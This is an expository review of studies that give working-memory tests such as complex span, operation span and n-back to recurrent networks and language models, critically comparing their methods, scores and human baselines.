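Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, introduced WorM, a benchmark of ten working-memory tests and a million trials. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and transformers from scratch on all ten tests at once. They used no human data in training, but compared the networks' results with human data from earlier publications.

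The complex span test in WorM follows the experiments of Vergauwe, Barrouillet and Camos on visual and spatial memory. A network sees one small picture at each step. It has to recall, in order, either a series of 4 × 4 grids with half the cells in red or the directions in which a ball moved. In between, it judges either whether a panel is red or blue (the visual task) or whether a pattern is symmetrical about its vertical axis (the spatial task). Sikarwar and Zhang call these judgements distractors. The two kinds of memory and two kinds of judgement make four versions of the test, each with 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps of judgements.

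People's recall fell as they made more judgements of either kind. In the largest LSTM, with 1,024 units, recall fell only as the number of symmetry judgements rose. Sikarwar and Zhang conclude that their symmetry task imposes a higher load on the network than their colour task. That is plausible, since recognising a panel's colour is very easy for a network. The symmetry patterns may also look more like the red grids that the network has to remember, and an interference theorist would expect that similarity to impair recall more.

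The result is weaker than it looks, however. Sikarwar and Zhang note that almost all their networks failed at complex span, even those with 1,024 units, which were enough for the other tests. A network that recalls little to begin with has little to lose, so a flat line may mean that the judgements did no harm or that there was nothing left to harm. They also give each network a score for how far its load effect differs from the human one:

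$$A = \left|\frac{\text{network's slope} - \text{human slope}}{\text{human slope}}\right|$$

A score of 0 means the same slope, and a flat line gives 1. For complex span, all twelve networks scored close to 1, and the LSTM with 1,024 units scored 0.991. If that score is taken at face value, the LSTM's recall was poor overall and hardly changed with load across the whole test, with only a small drop under symmetry judgements.

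WorM also converts seconds into steps. Each picture takes one step, which stands for 500 milliseconds if the picture is an item to remember and 1,700 milliseconds if it is a judgement. Load in WorM therefore differs from the cognitive load of Barrouillet and Camos, which is the share of the available time that the judgements occupy. If a judgement fills its whole step, that share is the same for one judgement (1.7 of 1.7 seconds) as for five (8.5 of 8.5 seconds), and only the number of judgements and the total delay increase. A network that takes one step per picture has no spare time within a step to refresh or remove anything, so a theory that explains forgetting by the balance between work and free time makes no clear prediction for it.

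Two of the other experiments suggest that a network's input during a delay matters more than the delay's length. Lengthening a blank delay from 0 to 6 steps did not significantly affect the largest LSTM's performance on a test of recognising patterns. On a test of noticing changes in a picture, an LSTM with 96 units performed perfectly when the screen stayed grey during the delay. When Sikarwar and Zhang replaced the grey with random noise, the same kind of network could not learn the test at all.

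The researchers define a network's capacity as its number of hidden units, which they set to 96, 256 or 1,024. They choose this number in advance rather than estimating it from test scores. More units usually gave better results. However, adding units also adds trainable weights, from 2 million in the smallest LSTM to 8 million in the largest, and a network with more weights may simply learn better. In a transformer, the number of hidden units determines how much detail the network can use to describe each picture, but doesn't limit how many pictures it can look back at.

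Soni and Frank (2025) study capacity itself in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*. Their network imitates circuits in the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, and its storage is deliberately limited. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to store several items in the same group of units, so that it could remember more items but each less precisely. The number of items it can hold therefore depends on what it has learned, and the experiment is about this trade-off between number and precision.

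### Recall curves that come from training

People who recall a list usually do best on its beginning and end. Networks often show the same pattern, though this may not mean their memory is limited in the way ours is. In WorM, an LSTM with 256 units recalled the first and last pictures best, with a stronger effect at the beginning. Sikarwar and Zhang suspected that the first picture shaped how the network stored all the later ones, but when they compared its internal states across steps, they found that it did not.

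Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, offer a different explanation, based on what a network's training rewards. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 language models from random starting weights on lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model has to list all the nouns in any order. In running span, a number from 1 to 7 follows the list, and the model has to list that many of the last nouns. If all seven numbers are equally likely, every answer includes the last noun, but only one in seven includes the seventh from the end.

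The models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and tended to start with the first noun and continue in order. Those trained on running span did best on the nouns nearest the end, as the cues required. When the researchers trained models on both tasks together, GPT-2 did well on the beginning and end of the list and worse in the middle, as people do. The one-billion-weight Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began its answers at either the beginning or the end of the list.

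The preference for the end of the list comes directly from the training task. Free recall rewards every noun equally, so the preference for the beginning must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues trace it partly to reading in one direction. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, had the same preference, whereas T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, did not. They also point to *attention sinks*, tokens at the start of the text that receive a large share of a transformer's attention weights although they carry little meaning. Disrupting the sinks removed the preference for the beginning and made free recall worse, but did not affect running span.

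Neither task has a processing task between the nouns, so neither is a complex span test, but the results are still a warning for anyone who trains a network on one. A transformer that has the whole list in its context window can produce a human-like curve because of the mixture of questions it was trained on. The same warning applies to overall scores, and *CogBattery* (2026) makes this point about pretrained language models that read a span test as a text prompt.

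### Networks that remember through other material

Several newer studies train networks to recall something after irrelevant material, which isn't the same as complex span. In *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026), a network reads a short list, then a long sequence of distractors, and then reproduces the list, in trials of up to 1,024 steps. Only the outputs at the end count, so the network never has to respond to the distractors, and the task tests retention over a long distance. One block of the network's state is also fixed so that it cannot fade. *Human-like working memory signatures emerge from intrinsically plastic artificial neurons* (2025) describes tests with a "distractor" before or after the target, but its networks were trained to retain both, so the distractor is a second list item.

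Shetty and Kreiman (2026), in *Déjà View*, come closer to the human test. They trained a single network on five tasks with photographs, using a cue to indicate which task to do. In the task most like complex span, which in effect has a set size of one, the network sees a sample picture, classifies up to 16 other pictures one by one, and then decides whether a test picture is the sample.

The network got the final question right more than 95 percent of the time when the wrong answer was a picture it had not seen before, and it classified individual pictures correctly about 80 percent of the time. Shetty and Kreiman also counted the trials in which every answer was correct. That share fell from 76.4 percent with one picture to classify to 31.9 percent with eight and 9.7 percent with 16. Memory for the sample hardly changed, so the drop came from having more questions to get wrong, not from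 forgetting. If the mistakes had been independent, the network would have classified all eight pictures correctly in 17 percent of trials and all 16 in 3 percent. The real figures are higher, so the mistakes tended to fall in the same trials.

The network showed a different weakness when the wrong test picture was one of the intervening pictures, which works like a lure in n-back because it looks familiar but is not the sample. When the network only had to ignore the intervening pictures, it accepted the lure every time if there was one intervening picture and in 8.3 percent of trials if there were 16. When it had to classify them, it accepted 15.3 percent of lures with either number. Its score above 97 percent with unseen pictures in the ignoring task therefore shows that it could tell old pictures from new ones, but not that it always knew which old picture was the sample.

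Delay alone did almost no harm to the network's accuracy, even though its memory fades continuously. Accuracy at matching a single picture was 92.5 percent without a delay and 94.2 percent with a blank delay of 256 time units. One reason is that the network, like SOB-CS, stores pictures together in one table of connection weights, $F$. To check a picture, it multiplies the table by a cue $k$ and partly uses the direction of the result. If fading shrinks every entry by the same factor $c$, the result changes from $Fk$ to $cFk$, which points in the same direction. Barrouillet and Camos assume that fading makes people lose items, but in this network uniform fading leaves much of the information intact.

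Adding pictures reduced accuracy much more. In two further tasks, the network had to detect repeated pictures. As the sequence grew from 4 pictures to 64, the share of new pictures that it wrongly called repeats rose from 15.3 to 51.4 percent when it answered after every picture, and from 4.2 to 91.7 percent when it answered once at the end. With blank time in place of the extra pictures, accuracy stayed at 94 percent or above in both tasks. Sequences of 64 were longer than any in training, so part of the rise in errors may be the kind of failure on longer input that the LSTM and the DNC showed in 2018. Shetty and Kreiman add that extra pictures also mean more updates to the memory, and that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

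## Giving operation span and reading span to language models

The networks in the previous section had to learn complex span from examples. A pretrained language model can already read instructions and do simple sums, so researchers can describe the test to it in a prompt, much as they would to a person. Two studies from 2026 gave language models operation span this way. The models recalled far more than people do in one study and clearly less in the other.

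### One trial, step by step

The researchers' software sends the test as a conversation, one piece at a time, and the model answers each piece before the next one arrives. The table shows a short trial modelled on an example in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), where models had to remember digits. The software first instructs the model to judge each equation and remember the number after it.

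| Step | New text for the model | Correct output | List items in the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 | False | none |
| 2 | 3, then 7 + (3 / 3) = 8 | True | 3 |
| 3 | 5, then (4 × 2) − 1 = 7 | True | 3, 5 |
| 4 | 9, then the signal to recall | 3, 5, 9 | 3, 5, 9 |

The software resends the whole conversation at every step, so at recall the model can still read the instructions, the three equations, the three digits and its own earlier answers. The model has to pick the right three digits out of fifteen, and could copy the wrong ones, since the 3 also appears in the equations.

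Reading span works the same way, with sentences to judge and words to remember. The prompt that de Langis and colleagues published is close to what a person would get, and it even includes the detail that the word will appear on a screen. Each set has two to six sentences, and three question marks signal that it is time to recall the words.

### Six open models and thirty prompts

De Langis and colleagues tested three open models, each in a small and a large size. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers, so they gave each test in 30 versions and averaged the results. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains how they made the versions. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the instructions in three ways and combined each paraphrase with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and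 capital letters.

The 2025 paper, which had no complex span tests, also shows why one prompt is not enough. When Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led the other by at least 10 percentage points under one prompt, a different prompt reversed the lead by at least as much 16 percent of the time.

The 2026 paper gives these average accuracies, with the number of weights in each model in billions (B):

| | Operation span | Reading span | 50 digits forward | 15 digits backward |
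|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| People (rough estimate) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All six models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and the researchers found no list length at which forward recall broke down. Reversing 15 digits was much harder. The digit columns count a list as correct only if every digit is right, which may make the failures look worse than they are. A model that got each digit right 89 percent of the time, independently of the others, would reverse only about 17 percent of its 15-digit lists correctly.

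De Langis and colleagues found that the models far outscored people on simple span but had a smaller lead on complex span. They take this as a sign that extra processing hinders retrieval in models, as it does in people. But part of the pattern follows from the scale, which stops at 1.00. Hardly anyone can repeat 50 digits, so a model can lead people by almost 1.00 on that task. If people score 0.53 on operation span, no model can lead by more than 0.47.

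It is fairer to compare the models' own recall with and without sums. They repeated lists of seven digits with an accuracy of at least 0.99. With sums in between, they recalled 92 to 99 percent of the items. The sums therefore seem to reduce recall slightly.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.82 between a model's number of weights and its average span score. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.98. Judging from the table, most of the correlation seems to come from backward digits and from one poor reading span score. On operation span, no large model scored higher than the small one from the same family.

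De Langis and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of a few models on reading span. The reasoning versions did no better, even though they write out their reasoning before answering and can repeat the list there. Reasoning helped some weaker models reverse digits, but not consistently. Most errors came from reasoning that never reached an answer or contained invented material. In one case, Qwen3-8B listed several words it had seen, then wrote that only the latest one counted because the user had given just one word in that round.

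The published span scores measure only recall, not how often the models judged the equations and sentences correctly. A model that answered "true" every time could therefore get the same score as one that did the sums. Psychologists usually check this accuracy when they test people.

### Fifty-four models and a check on short lists

The other study used many more models and got a much lower average. *CogArena* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychology tests to text, a collection that the current version of the paper calls CogBattery. It compares 54 open models with people's results from published experiments. The models come from 23 families and have between 0.36 and 141 billion weights. Each model gives one reply per step at a temperature of zero, so it always picks the most probable next token.

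In CogBattery's operation span, the models remember letters, and a letter counts only in its correct position. The list stays visible here too. According to the CogArena version of the paper, the software sends the instructions and the latest 30 lines of the conversation. If each sum, answer and letter takes one line, a set of seven takes 21 lines, so the whole set fits.

The models averaged 0.582, against 0.763 for people. The human figure comes from *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021), a study of false memories in which undergraduates at Arizona State University took the standard 75-letter test. On that test, people recalled about 57 letters on average, and the average model would have recalled about 44.

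That average combines two very different groups of models. Hou and colleagues applied a *minimal-performance gate*, which checks that a model can do an easy form of a task before its score on the harder form is interpreted. To pass, a model had to get at least half right on lists of three. Only 33 of the 54 models passed, and on average those 33 scored 0.066 above people, with a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.115. The interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable gap, though a lead of as much as 0.11 would also fit the data.

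The 33 models that passed therefore averaged about 0.83. For all 54 to average 0.582, the other 21 must have averaged about 0.19. These models could not reliably report three letters that were still in their input, which is very unlikely to reflect a limit on how much they can hold. On the corresponding check for digit span, also with lists of three, 53 of the 54 models passed, so about 20 models could copy a very short list but failed when sums came between the items.

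Some of the failures may come from the format of the answer, because a program has to find the letters in whatever text the model writes. In the CogArena version, excluding the operation span replies that the program could not read left too little data in parts of one analysis.

Selecting models that do well on a task raises their average on that task. Hou and colleagues checked for this by selecting the models on separate trials, and the models' lead over people stayed between 0.057 and 0.070. They did not screen the human participants in the same way, which favours the models, but the effect is probably small because few undergraduates would fail to recall half of a three-letter list.

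### Why one study puts models above people and the other below

The two studies use very different human scores, 0.53 and 0.763, but much of the difference seems to come from a mistake in units. De Langis and colleagues took theirs from Broadway and Engle (2010), who gave operation span and reading span to 89 people aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta and analysed the data of 88. The mean scores were 53.63 and 48.36 points out of a possible 75. The figures of 0.53 and 0.48 appear to come from treating these scores as if they were out of 100.

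Dividing by 75 gives means of 0.72 for operation span and 0.64 for reading span. The operation span mean is close to the 0.763 from Arizona. A difference of 0.04 or 0.05 between two samples is unremarkable because people's scores vary so much (the standard deviation in Atlanta was 17 points, or 0.23). With the corrected figures, all six models still score higher than people on operation span, but the average gap falls from 0.42 to about 0.24. On reading span, Qwen2-7B's 0.66 is now level with people.

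The tests themselves also differed, and the differences mostly favour the models in the study by de Langis and colleagues:

| | De Langis and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, with 7 to 72 billion weights | 54, with 0.36 to 141 billion weights |
| Items in operation span | Digits | Letters |
| Order of recall | The reading span prompt allows any order | A letter must be in its position |
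| Prompts | Average of 30 versions | One reply per step |
| Average model score, operation span | 0.95 | 0.582 |
| Human score as published | 0.53 | 0.763 |
| Human score out of 75 points | 0.72 | 0.763 |

If the words are *tunnel* and *dress*, a model that may answer in any order gets full marks for *dress, tunnel*, while a person in the Atlanta study would have scored nothing for the same mistake with letters. The models' reading span sets were also shorter, with two to six words compared with three to seven letters for people. People would probably have scored above 0.64 under the models' rules, so even the corrected comparison favors the models.

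The digits could have lowered the models' scores, because a digit is easier than a letter to confuse with part of an equation. Any such effect was small, since no model in the study scored below 0.92 on operation span.

Another difference is reply length, which Hou and colleagues limited to 128 tokens. That is plenty for seven letters, but a model that works through the sum in writing may run out of tokens before it gives the letters, and then it scores zero.

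Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models. CogBattery includes models with well under a billion weights, and its average counts them equally with the largest. Its nine models with 27 billion weights or more averaged about 0.91, which is 0.143 above people, and only two of them scored below the human mean. The six models tested by de Langis and colleagues averaged 0.95.

| Group of models | Average operation span score | Difference from 0.763 |
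|---|---|---|
| All 54 in CogBattery | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| The 33 that passed the gate | 0.83 | +0.07 |
| The 9 largest | 0.91 | +0.14 |
| The 6 of de Langis and colleagues | 0.95 | +0.19 |

So the studies agree fairly well about models that are large enough to follow the instructions. The remaining difference of about 0.05 could come from the order rule, the items, the prompts or the token limit, but the studies differ in all of these at once, so nobody can tell which. Size may not explain everything either, since the three smallest models that de Langis and colleagues tested, with 7 to 9 billion weights, scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on operation span.

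Neither study gave people the text version of the test, so a gap between a model's score and a person's mixes a difference in ability with the difference between reading a conversation and clicking through a timed program. De Langis and colleagues (2025) themselves called the comparison with people "inherently flawed" for memory.

### What is known about stronger models

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. De Langis and colleagues used open models from 2024 for their main results, and Hou and colleagues left out closed models. The nearest evidence comes from *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten memory tasks to 50 people online and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When given a plain description of each task, the models were close to perfect on all ten, including digit span, backward digit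 span and n-back. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, while people managed 6.88 digits on average.

None of the ten tasks is a complex span test. In the closest one, the model reads statements about who lives in which city, with people occasionally moving, and answers questions after every two statements. The questions interrupt the list but are also about the list, so they don't distract the model from what it has to remember.

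Models that do this well would probably have little trouble with seven letters and seven easy sums. But a score of 75 out of 75 would only show that the test was too easy to measure their limit, if they have one. Longer sets or harder sums might reveal it.

Wang and colleagues wanted models to forget as people do, so that they could stand in for people in experiments, but found this hard to achieve through prompting. Telling models that they were people in a psychology experiment had no effect on digit span, and reminding them that people have limited memory worked for only a few.

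Changing what the model could see worked better. The model wrote notes in a store with four entries, then answered from the notes alone. On digit span, this moved Qwen3-8B up by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the spread of scores matched people's. The store limits the number of notes but not their length, so a model could in principle write a whole list into one entry. Even so, this study comes closer than the others to keeping the model from looking back at the list.

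### Using sums to load a model while it reads

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, kept the arithmetic from Turner and Engle's operation span but replaced the memory list with a sentence to understand. They wanted to find out whether a model processes a sentence differently when it also has to do arithmetic.

People under load tend to rely on what is likely. If they read "The cocktail blended the bartender", they may take it to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, because that is more plausible. Psychologists call this *rational inference*. Emura and Sugawara measured it by comparing accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences. The gap in accuracy should widen if a reader relies more on plausibility and less on grammar.

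They gave models the same sentences in three conditions:

- In the single task, the model reads the sentence and answers a yes-or-no question about it.
- In the noisy single task, a sum runs through the sentence one piece at a time, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x1", and the model should ignore it.
- In the dual task, the model reads the same mixture, but has to solve the sums as well as answer the question.

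In research on people, the sums would be called a distraction in the noisy condition and an interruption in the dual condition. Both conditions use the same text, so the mixed text alone can't explain any difference between them.

To compare them, Emura and Sugawara subtracted accuracy on implausible sentences from accuracy on plausible ones in each condition, and then compared the results:

$$D = (\text{plausible} - \text{implausible})_{\text{dual}} - (\text{plausible} - \text{implausible})_{\text{noisy}}$$

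A positive D means that solving the sums pushed the reader towards plausibility. A small version of the experiment was also run with 33 people, but only 14 met the accuracy requirements. The gap was 0.064 in the dual task, 0.035 in the noisy task and 0.025 in the single task, so D was about 0.03. This is in the expected direction, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini generally fit the hypothesis, with a wider gap in the dual task than in either of the other tasks. The effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini because they scored near 100 percent in every task. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse whenever the text contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them, so mixing sums into the text seems to have caused their difficulty.

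The mistakes suggest that the first three models may have relied on the main words and their order. These models were most often wrong about sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which sounds fine without the small words: "chef sent friend gift". GPT-4o also often misread passives, such as the bartender who "was blended by the cocktail".

Plausibility seems to have had an effect separate from any tendency to say yes, which is another possible cause. These three models did make more errors when the right answer was no, but their gap also widened when the right answer was yes, where a tendency to say yes would have helped them.

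Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task uses up resources the model needs for grammar, but the prompts allow a simpler explanation. Unlike the noisy prompt, the dual-task prompt tells the model to prioritize the sums over the question about the sentence, and to write out every sum and its result before answering. A model could do worse on the sentence because it was told that the sentence mattered less, or because it had just written several lines of arithmetic. A condition in which the model copies the sums without solving them, with no instruction about priorities, would help separate these explanations.

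The sentence also stays in the context window, so the model does not have to remember it while doing the sums. The experiment tests whether doing two things at once changes how a model uses text that it can still read. The results differed even between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Emura and Sugawara could not say whether design, training or something else caused the difference.

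## What goes wrong when a human test is given to a model

A tester can copy the sums, letters and scoring rule of operation span into a prompt in an afternoon, but the copy leaves out several things that give a person's score its meaning. Some of these omissions cause problems during the trial. Others cause problems only when the model scores badly, when the tester needs a human score for comparison, or when someone has to say what ability the score measures.

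### A list in plain view and no clock

In both operation span studies, the letters or digits were still in the context window when the model had to recall them. Six of the 13 tests in *CogBattery* leave material in view that people had to remember, and three more drop the time limits. The clearest case is a word-learning test, in which people go through the same 16 words five times and recall them after each round. People started at 7.2 words and gained about 1.5 per round. The models could copy the list, which left them almost nothing to learn, and they started at 13.5 words and lost about 0.3 per round.

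*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) measured how much people benefit from seeing a record of all their earlier moves, which models always have. Participants searched boxes for hidden tokens and tried not to reopen boxes that could not contain one. Eleven people scored 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with the record, which closed about four fifths of the gap to a perfect score.

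Haznitrama and colleagues think the test is still worth giving, because a model has to work out from the record which boxes remain. Several models scored near zero on the hardest picture version even with the full record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the software added a text description of the picture. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, but trouble reading the picture would explain it at least as well.

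Their argument fits the box search better than operation span, because the box search, like backward digit span, requires the participant to do something with the remembered items. The sums in operation span don't change the letters, so when the letters are in view, the task requires only easy arithmetic and finding up to seven letters in a short text.

The lack of a time limit causes a separate problem. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2025) had models write out the most recent letters before each n-back answer. Accuracy rose considerably, even in weak models. People would not have time to write out the letters before the next one arrived, and Hu and Lewis point out that doing so turns n-back into a task that allows rehearsal.

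Writing out reasoning also changes the flanker task, in which people respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours, which sometimes call for a different response. People answer in 300 to 500 milliseconds, and psychologists measure how much the conflict slows them down. De Langis and colleagues could not time models in this way, so they measured accuracy and the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. On conflicting rows, Llama 3.1 8B got 47 percent right. A version that reasons in writing got 91 percent, but wrote several hundred tokens for each row.

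### Did the model understand the task?

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave 1-back, 2-back and 3-back to GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. At each level it went through 50 sequences of 24 letters, 8 of them matches, and answered after every letter. The score was sensitivity, which allows for a tendency to report too many matches:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

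Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model that catches 69 percent of the matches and wrongly reports 31 percent of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n at which d′ falls to about 1, which was 3 for GPT-3.5. Because people's accuracy also drops clearly at 3-back, they concluded that ChatGPT has a limit much like the human one, and that this limit might come from its architecture.

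Some of their own data fit this poorly. They defined the limit as d′ near 1 for models but as a clear drop in performance for people, so the shared figure of 3 depends partly on the choice of rules. When they surrounded each letter with a few symbols such as # and %, d′ was no longer reliably above 1 even in 1-back. The symbols more likely made the letter hard to pick out than reduced the model's capacity to one letter. They also tested six open models with 6 to 13 billion weights, which did about as badly on 1-back as on 3-back. If memory had been the limit, their scores should have fallen as n rose.

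Hu and Lewis reused the letter sequences but made the model name the letter it was comparing the current one with, as in "f and r are different". The answer shows how far back the model looked. Each test began with a worked example of 24 letters. For four of their eight models, the table gives the share of answers that named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
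| Qwen 1.5, 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Under 2-back instructions, the Qwen model did 1-back instead, naming the letter one step back almost every time. Hu and Lewis also measured the probability the model assigned to complete sets of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back answers, and the 1-back answers were the most probable even after the worked example. They then gave it short practice sequences and corrected each mistake, but in ten attempts it never gave two correct answers in a row. If a person kept answering like this, an experimenter would explain the instructions again and would not record a memory score.

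Gemma 2 27B scored much like GPT-3.5 and favored the right answers only after seeing the worked example. In the 2-back task, it started correctly but shifted to 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. It shifted more when Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers among its earlier replies. The model's own replies stay in the conversation, so each mistake also serves as an example for the next answer.

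Llama 3.1 70B could do the task from the instructions alone, and its accuracy fell only gradually as n rose. At 10-back it answered correctly 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent when the prompt first worked through the easier versions. These figures appear to include the first ten of the 24 answers, for which the right answer is "none" because there is no letter ten steps back. If the model got those ten right, it found the right letter in only 26 percent of the remaining cases, or 51 percent after the easier versions. Guessing among the 20 possible letters would give 5 percent, so the model was still doing the task, though with difficulty.

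Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding explains part of the low scores. They looked most closely at the slide from 2-back into 1-back in Gemma, so their explanation of GPT-3.5's scores depends on the two models being similar. Engle and Kane's theory can also be used to defend Gong and colleagues. If working-memory capacity is mainly the ability to keep to a goal despite competing material, a model that starts on 2-back and slides into 1-back has failed to use that ability. I think this defence supports the claim that something like attention control failed, but not the claim of a limit of about three letters. It also does not apply to the Qwen model, which never took up the goal.

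A minimal-performance gate should catch a model like Qwen, but it is a weak guard against sliding. In CogBattery, 32 of the 54 models passed the n-back gate, which requires a model to answer "match" reliably more often for true matches than for other letters. Nineteen of those 32 had a balanced accuracy below 0.60 (guessing gives 0.50).

### Wording, answer format and familiar items

Models that understand a task can still score very differently after a change that a person would hardly notice. In earlier work by de Langis and colleagues, changing the prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. Their 2026 study found similar swings on a card-sorting task, where people match cards by colour, shape or number and use feedback to work out which rule applies and when it changes. Llama 3.1 70B got 31 percent right with instructions close to the human ones, 50 percent when the prompt added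 advice on strategy, and 40 percent when that advice was arranged under headings. Gemma 2 27B got 31, 41 and 20 percent under the same three prompts.

The answer format can change a ranking just as easily. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a text version of Raven's matrices, with strings of characters in place of patterns, and presented the same 200 puzzles in two answer formats.

| | Choose among eight answers | Write the answer |
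|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.690 | 0.555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.560 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| People (nine per format) | 0.430 | 0.444 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models in one format and first in the other. Its score rose by 0.065, which could be chance, but the other two models' scores fell by 0.135 and 0.175, which is too large to be chance. People scored almost the same in both formats, though nine people are too few to rule out a difference.

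CogBattery includes a test in which models judge whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on their answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which was right 87 percent of the time and always bet low. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and ran the test with the labels both ways round. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time. These models seem to have chosen by label, so their bets are not evidence of how confident they were.

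Following the human procedure more closely does not always help. People usually practise with an experimenter who corrects them, so Hu and Lewis tried the same with models. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right letter in 93 percent of 3-back answers after a plain worked example, but in only 62 percent after interactive practice. Gemma 2 27B improved slightly on 2-back and got slightly worse on 3-back.

Published test items may also be in a model's training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models for contamination from four widely used psychological questionnaires. They found strong contamination for popular questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, a personality test. Models had memorised items and could adjust their answers to reach a given target score.

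Complex span is less vulnerable to training-data contamination than a questionnaire, because a fresh random list of letters cannot have been in the training data. A model may still have seen the processing material in training. CogBattery takes its equations from public pools, and for digit span and n-back it replays public sequences from a human study. Its researchers did not test for contamination. A model that had memorised the equations would gain little, since operation span scores count only the letters. But familiarity with the reading span sentences could make them easier to judge, which would weaken the interruption.

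### Human figures from other tests and other people

Testers need a human score to say whether a model is better or worse than people, and most take one from an old study. De Langis and colleagues took theirs from several. Their estimate of how many people can reverse seven digits comes from a study of elderly people, with a mean of 5.4 digits and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their human figure for card sorting comes from people who sorted for 252 trials, while the models had 102 and were given examples of each rule. The unit error in their operation span figure, described in the previous section, was easier to miss because the scores came from other people's tests, which used different scales.

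Changing the version of a test can shift people's scores by more than the gap between people and models. On the picture version of Raven's matrices that Haznitrama and colleagues used, people averaged 0.814 in an earlier study. On their text version, people averaged 0.430 or 0.444. GPT-5 scored 0.540 on the text version, which is far below people's average on the picture version but above their average on the text version. Different people took the two versions and the text groups were tiny, so some of the difference in people's scores may come from who took part.

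The difficulty level can also determine whether models or people score higher. In CogBattery, models scored 0.750 and people 0.327 on nine digits forward, but on three digits backward models scored 0.611 and people 0.961. A study that used only one of these lists would show a large advantage for either models or people.

Chance variation in who took the human tests seems to be a smaller problem. When Hou and colleagues treated the human averages as exact, 104 of their comparisons showed a reliable gap between models and people. When they allowed for sampling error, 95 of the gaps remained. This check covers only chance variation among people who took the original version, not the effect of turning the test into text.

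### Do the scores hang together as they do in people?

People's span scores are useful mainly because they correlate with other things, such as reasoning and reading comprehension. These correlations could be quite different across models, and *CogBattery* and other recent studies have started to check. The precedent from personality testing is discouraging. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two studies that looked for the factors behind models' answers to personality tests and found arbitrary ones that did not match the human factors.

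De Langis and colleagues compared their models' spans with the models' scores on two tests of other *executive functions*, the abilities people use to steer their thinking, such as switching rules or resisting an automatic response. The models had larger spans than people but sorted 12 to 52 percent of the cards correctly, against 77 percent for people. On conflicting flanker rows they got 40 to 60 percent right, against about 95 percent for people. De Langis and colleagues report that larger spans did not go with better scores on these tests in the models, although they do in people. They suggest that models are limited by executive functions other than working memory.

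The gap in average scores is large, but six models are far too few to show that a correlation is missing. In a rough calculation from their published averages, operation span correlates with card sorting at 0.34, −0.12 or 0.26, depending on the card-sorting prompt. For the same three prompts, backward digit span correlates with card sorting at 0.32, 0.74 and 0.32. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.34 runs from −0.65 to 0.90, which includes any correlation one might find in people. Operation span scores also ranged only from 0.92 to 0.99, so there was little variation between models to correlate with card sorting.

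If models' working-memory scores were unrelated to their conflict scores on the flanker task, that would not set them apart from people. Among the 270 people in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, working-memory capacity was strongly related to fluid intelligence but had almost no relation to conflict in the flanker task.

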